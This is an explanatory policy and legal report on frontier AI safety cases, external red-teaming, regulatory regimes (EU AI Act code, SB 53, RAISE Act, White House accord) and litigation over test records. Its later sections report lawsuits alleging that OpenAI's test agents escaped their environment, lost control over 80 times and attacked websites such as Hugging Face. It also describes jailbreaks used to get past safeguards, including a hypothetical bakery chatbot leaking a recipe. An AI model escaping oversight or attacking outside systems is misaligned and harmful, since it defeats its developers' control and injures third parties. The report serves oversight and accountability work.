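Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, sees a more basic problem than selective evidence. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgements. Pressure to continue will then push them towards approval, and companies will carry on as before with official approval. Westover also objects that a company can be dangerous without releasing anything, for instance if a thief takes the model. This objection applies to the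 published example because a thief doesn't have to get past the company's filters, and part of the example's evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them.

The usual reply is to assign someone else to find the defeaters. OpenAI has adopted a version of this for training, though not for releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, proposes that the company produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

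A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's rules for reviewing the safety case for a training run. Once the case is finished, a colleague writes a dissent report on any weaknesses in it, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines it. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

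Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group therefore can't stop a release on its own, even if it finds a serious defeater.

A dissent report by a colleague is a good start, but the colleague has the same employer and probably the same deadline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could launch on time. OpenAI also initially dismissed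 several security flaws that independent researchers had found. The company now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on such reports. Finding these defeaters did little good because nobody was required to address them.

Outsiders already review safety arguments on a small scale. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined an OpenAI analysis of a training mistake and mostly agreed with it. Such reviews depend on staff being able to talk to outsiders, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies written after the company dismissed all three. They have an obvious stake in the dispute, but they also know how OpenAI writes its safety cases, and Wang had co-led its safety-case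 programme.

Outsiders can make a difference only if the developer gives them the full test record, answers each defeater in writing, and holds the release until it has done so. The developer could also pay for every defeater that changes the case, as it already pays for jailbreaks. These steps would largely address the complaint about one-sidedness. They wouldn't fully answer Westover, because two honest reviewers may still disagree about whether a doubt is serious enough to stop a launch. His objection is strongest for claims about a model's goals or what it might do in untested circumstances. It is weaker for a claim such as "ten professionals won't find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours each", which any one of the ten can disprove.

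### Whether developers act on outside findings

A developer needs a decision rule even if its safety argument is perfect. The published example assumes that the developer has fixed T, the highest acceptable risk. Real companies describe their limits in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

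All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, so a safety case has no fixed T to argue towards. Most developers scored near zero in the category that included open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. Under most frameworks, developers committed to test for known dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not to look for unknown ones. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

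The study graded written commitments, so it would have underrated a company that does more than it promises and overrated one that breaks its promises. Developers have also revised their rules since then. But the vague wording is still a practical problem, because if a framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, a red team can prove that a safeguard has failed without knowing what the company will do about it.

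In November 2026 *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what companies had done. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. From the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, they kept the 211 that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

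For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found one for 25 findings and none for the other 154 (86%).

The 86% of findings with no documented response may include weaknesses that developers repaired quietly, or repaired publicly without crediting the finding. The study also draws on published reports, so it probably misses many private red-team findings that developers dealt with before a launch. But a repair that outsiders can't see is of little use in a safety case they are supposed to check, because the next red team can't test it and readers of the original finding have to assume that the weakness may still be there.

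The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures: guaranteed access, a required response, and a later check that the company has fixed the problem.

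## What laws and regulators require developers to test and disclose

In the United States, a developer can usually ignore a red team's finding without breaking any law written for AI, unless its own published rules commit it to act. The European Union has stricter rules and comes closest to requiring outside testing, through a voluntary code with two exemptions.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify who should do the testing. The Act's list of required documentation mentions "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a company can meet the Act's terms using only its own employees.

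The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for more. Developers may sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although the code says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, have to demonstrate compliance another way.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, signatories must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own staff. They may skip this in two situations:

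- *The model is similarly safe.* The developer shows that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It does this by comparing benchmark scores and features such as the architecture, so it usually needs inside knowledge of both models.
- *Nobody suitable is available.* The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

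A developer that uses either exemption must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The "similarly safe" exemption is sensible for small updates, but it suits capabilities better than safeguards, because two versions of a model can have the same benchmark scores even though one is much easier to jailbreak.

The code counts evaluators as independent if they don't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management, and are free from its control when reaching conclusions. Like the control clause in AEF-1, this wording covers ties to the developer under test but not ties to its competitors.

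The code also includes a version of the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024. Signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their models after launch and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must follow rules, such as those on user data and responsible disclosure. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The developer chooses who gets this access, so uninvited testers still have no such protection.

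Signatories report their evaluations and safeguards to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could therefore leave out a red team's report because of a non-disclosure agreement that the developer wrote. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

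Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after launch. This provision of the code doesn't mention raw logs, so a developer could keep the statement "1,000 attempts, 14 breaks" but delete the logs of those attempts, and nobody could then regrade them.

Getting past a model's safeguards during a test doesn't normally count as a serious incident, because nobody is harmed. But if a model under test breaks into a real company's website, as happened in one of OpenAI's outside tests, the developer may have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The developer may also have to update its Model Report if someone finds a universal jailbreak after launch that undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

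Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fine if a developer answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

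### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest duties are for large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. A developer could comply by writing that it seldom uses third parties. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

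An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers dropped the requirement before they passed the bill.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted material for five years. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly address Apollo Research's complaint that testing starts too late, but they don't give outsiders access to those models.

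SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that writes "outside experts found no universal jailbreak" but omits that they had only an afternoon to test may violate this rule, even if the sentence is true. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. A promise in its framework to hire a red team before each launch is therefore enforceable, which unfortunately gives the developer a reason to write "may" instead of "will".

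The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version lawmakers first passed would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amendments replaced most of that version with wording close to California's. New York is stricter in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

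Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that other states have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

### The White House accord

Congress has not passed a law on testing frontier models. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the government can't block a launch. The administration finished its framework for these tests in August. It had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so the public couldn't tell how demanding the tests were.

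On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. The companies promised to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord suggests that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

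The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December:

- *By December 31, 2026,* each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- *By January 31, 2027,* it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

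The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. A company could also keep every promise in the accord without letting an outsider attack its model, if the auditor only reads documents and interviews staff.

| Regime | Who must test | Who may see the record | How long developers keep it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk; signatories also use outsiders unless exempt | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | At least 10 years for a description of the tests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
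| California's SB 53 | Large developers, as set out in their own frameworks; outsiders are optional | The public gets a summary; the emergency office gets summaries on internal use | 5 years for redacted material; no rule for test logs | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | The public gets a summary; the new state office oversees developers | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
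| White House accord | Auditors assess internal controls | The company's board committee | No rule | None |

### How regulators get unpublished records

None of these regimes requires a developer to publish its full test record, but a regulator may still be able to demand it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. If the bakery started selling its chatbot to other shops and advertised that no tester had ever got a recipe out of it, the FTC could ask for the advertisement and the test log, and compare the claim with the entry for March 9.

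The FTC made similar requests of Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in an investigation it had begun that summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Red-team records would be an obvious thing to look for among the documents on safeguards. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

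The FTC can send a civil investigative demand without a judge's permission. The company that receives it can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company would be in contempt only if it disobeyed that order. The FTC generally keeps what it receives confidential, so its staff may read a test record that the public never sees.

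Curi's source said that demands would later also go to "third party AI organizations". If these include outside testers, they won't be able to refuse by citing a confidentiality agreement. A regulator could then use the hashes described earlier to check whether the testers' copy of a record matches the developer's.

No American law written for AI requires a company to keep its red-team logs before it expects an investigation. If the company routinely deletes them after 90 days, the FTC may get little more than the published report.

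The accord could also matter to the FTC, even though it isn't binding. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, the statement may be deceptive. The penalty would be for the false statement, so a company that hires no auditor and makes no claims about one is much harder to pursue.

### Whether "evaluation" includes a determined attacker

None of these laws requires developers to pay attackers or to let them change their methods after a failure. California and New York require assessments but let developers choose the method. The AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify how long attackers must try or whether they may adapt.

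The EU code comes closer to requiring adaptive red-teaming. It lists red-teaming among several acceptable kinds of evaluation and expects testers to match the elicitation skills of realistic misusers. Safeguards must also hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The Act's "state of the art" standard could reasonably be read as no longer accepting a fixed list of old jailbreaks, since Nasr and colleagues showed that testing with such lists can badly overstate how well a defence works. But a developer that ran 5,000 old attacks could still reply that it had conducted adversarial testing and documented every attack.

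Regulators could remove the doubt without prescribing a testing method. They could require the developer to state what kind of attacker it has in mind, give testers at least that attacker's means, let testers revise failed attacks, and report how many hours the testers spent.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

The main argument for legally requiring external testing is that developers currently choose their own testers and don't have to invite them back. A company that pays for a long, hard test may also lose time to a competitor that doesn't. Requiring every large developer to undergo testing would reduce both problems, especially if someone other than the developer chose the testers.

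Disclosure rules alone don't provide outside verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes California's expert report on frontier AI, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public. The group fears that without outside verification, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. An attorney general can't easily prove that a summary is misleading if nobody outside the company has seen the evidence behind it.

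Cost is a weaker objection for large companies than for small ones. The ten-person exercise described earlier takes 400 hours and costs $120,000, at $250 an hour plus $2,000 of usage per tester. Twenty a year would cost $2.4 million, or about 0.5% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large under California law. The four-week delay could cost more, because competitors release models every few months. Regulators can limit the delay by letting testing begin before the final version is ready and by accepting small updates without a full new test.

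Secrecy is a more serious concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that adequate access under the EU code can include a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. A leak of that version could do more harm than the test prevents. But testers don't need their own copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses technical measures that would let outsiders examine a model remotely while protecting both the developer's data and the evaluators. For the most dangerous material, a government institute with vetted staff is probably a better choice than a contractor. Many safeguard tests need only ordinary customer access, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse them.

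The shortage of qualified testers is the hardest objection to answer. If every developer suddenly needed outside experts, some would hire people who couldn't break a weak safeguard, then cite the testers' failure as evidence of safety. California's draft dealt with the shortage by delaying its requirement until 2030, a long time for such a fast-changing technology. The EU code instead excuses developers that can't find qualified testers, but they may not have searched hard or offered attractive terms.

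A duty to commission external red-teaming could first apply to the few models that pose the greatest risks. Regulators could require each red team to qualify by breaking an older model with a known weakness, and could publish a list of the teams that pass. A developer that claimed it couldn't find a tester would then have to say which listed teams it had asked and what it had offered them.

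## How a test record becomes evidence in a lawsuit

Even where no law requires outside testing, a developer may have to show a court the tests it did run. In *discovery*, the pretrial stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other, and sometimes people or companies outside the case, to hand over documents. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the case first, so discovery can bring out logs that no regulator has asked for.

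Suppose the bakery puts version 2.4 of its chatbot on the website in April. In May a stranger gets the chatbot to reveal the ginger cake recipe and posts the recipe online. The confectioner sues in a California court. His lawyer wants finding 7, which records tester C's break on March 9, the repair that evening and the 60 hours of testing that followed.

The main AI lawsuits of 2026 are also in California's state courts, which follow the state's Evidence Code. The code mostly matches the Federal Rules of Evidence but differs on some points that affect test records.

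### Getting hold of the record

The bakery has to preserve its records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. In *Victor Valley* (2023), a California appeals court held that this duty begins only when a suit is probable, not just possible. A break that the bakery repaired before launch probably doesn't meet that standard, but an angry email from the confectioner in May does. From then on, the bakery has to stop any automatic deletion of its logs. A federal judge can tell the jury to assume that lost logs were unfavorable to the bakery only if the bakery meant to deprive the confectioner of them, and the remedies for a careless loss are milder.

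The confectioner's lawyer then demands every record of tests on the chatbot's safeguards. The bakery can object that the demand is too broad or too expensive, but courts have ordered AI companies to produce a great deal. One court ordered OpenAI to give the *New York Times* 20 million user chats (Austin, 2026, *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*). In May 2026 another court ruled that one side could obtain the prompts an expert had used to pick out documents for review.

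The lawyer can also subpoena tester C, who isn't a party to the case. C's confidentiality agreement won't prevent this, though the bakery will probably get a chance to object. C's copy of the log is worth having because C had no reason to delete embarrassing entries. C can explain under oath why "minor" was the wrong word for the finding.

The bakery will probably ask the judge for a *protective order*, which limits who may see the documents. These orders commonly let the confectioner read ordinary test records but allow only his lawyers and experts to see the most sensitive pages. They might have to use an offline computer in a locked room to read C's attack, as lawyers often do with source code. But once a lawyer uses a page at trial or in an important motion, the public can usually read it unless the judge finds a strong reason to seal it. As with redactions, the bakery has a good reason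 to seal the method but not the outcome.

### Getting the record before a jury

The lawyer has to show that the log is genuine, which courts call *authentication*. The standard is low, and C's testimony that this is the log C kept would normally be enough. In a federal court, a qualified person can instead certify in writing that the file's hash matches the original's. Authentication doesn't establish that C's entries were correct.

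The log must also be relevant, meaning that it makes a disputed fact at least slightly more or less likely. The bakery will object that C broke version 2.3 while the stranger broke version 2.4. This objection will probably fail if the lawyer only wants to show that the bakery knew such leaks could happen. It is much stronger if the lawyer wants to show that version 2.4 was defective. Courts then usually want the two failures to be substantially similar, so an expert might have to show that the stranger used a variation of C's attack.

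The rule against *hearsay* is harder to satisfy. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. C's entry for March 9 reads "got the recipe, all nine ingredients". The entry is hearsay if the lawyer offers it to prove that the chatbot gave away the recipe, but not if the lawyer offers it to prove that the bakery had received a warning by that evening, because the warning reached the bakery whether or not C was right. A judge can admit the entry only as proof of the warning and tell the jury not to treat it as proof of the leak.

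There are several ways to get the entry admitted as proof of the leak too:

- *Business records.* Courts admit records that somebody made at the time as a regular part of their work, if the circumstances suggest they are reliable. C's numbered log is a good candidate. The federal exception also covers opinions, but California's covers only acts, conditions and events. C's view that the attack "requires no knowledge of baking" might therefore get into a federal trial but not a Californian one.
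- *The other side's own statements.* The confectioner can use the bakery's statements against it. In federal court this usually includes what employees wrote about their own work. California generally requires that the employer authorized the employee to speak for it, so an engineer's message that "this filter is hopeless" is easier to use in federal court.
- *The chatbot's answer.* Under both sets of rules only a person can make a statement, so the recipe that the chatbot printed isn't hearsay.

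The bakery can't use its own statements in this way to defend itself. To prove that its testers worked 60 hours without a break, it needs the testers in court or a log that counts as a business record.

Jurors will also need experts to explain what those 60 hours show. In federal court, the side offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and a reliable method. California judges can also exclude speculative expert opinions. In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known error rate among the factors a judge may consider, so an expert who relies on an AI grader should know how often it raises false alarms.

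A draft federal rule, published for comment in August 2025 and not in force, would apply the same reliability test to a machine's output when no expert presents it. Under this rule, a developer couldn't avoid questions about its AI grader by submitting the scores without a witness.

### What the finding can prove

The confectioner has a contract with the bakery, so he can sue over the broken promise of secrecy without proving that the bakery knew of any weakness. Most people harmed by a frontier model have no such contract. Suppose finding 7 had been a jailbreak that got a model to help with attacks on company networks. Suppose also that the developer repaired the filter and launched the model, and that a criminal later used a similar jailbreak to shut down a clinic's computers, which injured a patient.

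The patient could sue for *negligence*. She would have to prove that the developer owed her reasonable care, that it didn't take that care, and that this caused her injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm that it would remove, and *L* is the size of the loss. If a stricter filter costs $1 million and lowers the yearly probability of a $100 million loss from 3% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $2 million, so leaving it out looks careless. Courts seldom do this calculation with real numbers. As in a safety case, the red team's record could supply only part of the estimate of *P*.

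The developer will argue that the criminal is to blame. This defense is weaker if the danger of such a crime is what made the developer's conduct careless, and finding 7 helps to show that the developer could foresee that danger. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A red team's record would do little to answer the first argument, because it can show that the developer knew of a general danger but not that it knew of a particular criminal's plans.

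Under strict *product liability*, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defective product injured her. In California, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, *Barker v. Lull* (1978) requires the developer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the patient shows that the design caused her injury. A developer with no test records would find that difficult. If she instead claims that the developer failed to warn of a risk, she has to show that the risk was known or knowable at the time, and finding 7 is direct evidence that the developer knew.

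A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. One injured patient or one jailbreak isn't enough. Courts have decided such cases on the basis of old company documents. In *ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and the state had to prove that they knew of the hazard at the time.

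California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. A test record matters most under this law when it contradicts an advertisement. The attorney general can ask for penalties, but private plaintiffs can't. They can sue only if they have lost money or property.

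| Theory | Finding 7 as evidence against the developer | Finding 7 as evidence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It knew that this kind of attack was possible | It repaired the filter the same day and kept testing |
| Product liability | It knew of a risk and didn't warn users | The repaired version withstood 60 hours of attack |
| Public nuisance | It launched with knowledge of the hazard | One repaired failure isn't a widespread hazard |
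| Unfair competition | It advertised that no tester had broken the model | Its public summary reported the break accurately |

A jury could read the same page as evidence for or against the developer, and small details may decide which. C's objection to the word "minor" would hurt the developer most if nobody had answered it. If a manager had explained in writing the next day why the company disagreed, the objection would look more like a normal part of careful work. Austin quotes Harshita Ganesh as saying that "a paper trail will make or break a company." She expects companies with well-documented, repeated safety tests to be in a materially better position than others.

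But under strict liability, a developer that took all reasonable care may still have to compensate the patient for harm caused by a defect. The record would then help the developer mainly against punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

### Repairs made after the harm

After the attack on the clinic, the developer adds a stricter filter. The patient's lawyer wants to tell the jury that the company could have done this sooner. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, the lawyer can't use the new filter to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The lawyer may still mention it for another purpose, such as disputing a claim by the developer that no better filter was feasible.

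California's rule is narrower and excludes later repairs only as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a defect unrepaired, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. A California jury may therefore be allowed to consider the new filter when deciding whether the model was defective, but not when deciding whether the developer was negligent.

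Both rules cover only measures that the developer took after the harm. The bakery changed its filter in March and the recipe leaked in May, so neither rule excludes evidence of the March repair. If a developer patches its safeguards every week, the same patch may come after one harm and before another. For example, if criminals attack one clinic on May 20 and another on June 10, the rules can cover a June 3 patch in the first clinic's case but not in the second's.

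Many federal courts also distinguish between a repair and the investigation that led to it. The patient's lawyer might therefore be able to use a red-team report written after the attack even if the court excludes evidence of the patch.

### The suits of 2026

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which contains allegations that the plaintiff still has to prove. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General pleads the facts "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

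California filed that suit on November 16, over the attack on Hugging Face in July and similar incidents. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The events took place during OpenAI's own testing, so the state isn't relying on an external red team's record, but it will need the same kinds of evidence, such as logs, warnings and internal rules.

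Knowledge that a model was dangerous is weak evidence of wrongdoing by itself, because testing such a model with its safeguards off can be a sign of care. California has a better argument if it can prove that OpenAI knew the test environment was unsafe. OpenAI's own rules may help the state prove this. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for.

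The state also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If OpenAI said this, the hearsay rule would not bar the state from using the company's own statement against it. But the court will need the exact words. The complaint gives the number as "over 80", while the attorney general's press release gives it as "at least 80". Neither figure shows how serious each incident was or whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

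Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap of more than 50 would support the claim that OpenAI misled the public if the company had implied that its list was complete.

OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also quotes the company's complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be relevant to what a reasonable developer would have done, but a common practice can still be careless.

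The two sides also disagree about access to records. The attorney general served an investigative subpoena on September 30. He says OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Now that there is a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the rest.

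The state wants court orders against the alleged practices, the return of money, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either amount.

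Four days earlier, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026) reports that the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, they rely heavily on executives' warnings. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of advanced AI, press reports of incidents, and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

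These documents may show that the companies knew of the risk in general, but not how any particular safeguard performed. The press reports are also hearsay if the non-profits offer them to prove that the incidents happened. As private plaintiffs, the non-profits also have to show that they themselves lost money or property. If the suit survives the early motions, discovery could reach the test records of five developers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling or defendant's response on file as of November 13. Meta declined to comment.

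The lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on its users are more likely to depend on red-team records. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve of them in February. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. They also allege that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Ganesh expects the plaintiffs to seek internal safety evaluations, model cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), red-teaming records and other documents about known risks.

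OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Austin expects AI companies to also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, and on the First Amendment, on the theory that a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The defenses don't all affect test records equally. If OpenAI wins the service argument, the plaintiffs lose their strict liability claims but can still use the records to prove negligence.

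In a similar complaint from June, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiff adds a claim for *negligent undertaking*. Under this theory, someone who takes on a task to protect others must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to take it on. A plaintiff could argue that a company that promises to test its model for dangerous behavior has taken on such a task. The company would reply that its tests were for its own decisions and that the plaintiff never relied on them.

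Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, also from June, makes a more specific allegation about testing. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week, that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed". A dated test plan and a log of hours would be strong evidence for or against this account. The Florida Attorney General pleads from personal knowledge only about the defendants' public statements, and on information and belief about the rest.

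Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. A developer facing such lawsuits may receive the same request for its test records many times, and a page that one court unseals is available to the plaintiffs in every other case.

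### Whether lawyers can keep the record private

A company can withhold some documents as *privileged*. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If C emails the log to the bakery's lawyer, the confectioner may not get that email, but he can still ask C under oath whether the chatbot gave away the recipe on March 9.

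*Work product* protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. This can include a consultant's report, but the other side may get the factual parts if it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable alternative. California protects a lawyer's written impressions absolutely, even if no one expects a lawsuit. Neither rule covers a report just because a lawyer received a copy.

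The Capital One case of 2020 shows where the limits are. The bank had a standing contract with the security company Mandiant when it discovered in 2019 that a hacker had taken the data of about 100 million people. Its outside law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work on much the same terms, except that Mandiant would send its report to the law firm. The bank paid at first from its existing retainer, which it had classified as a business expense. It later gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

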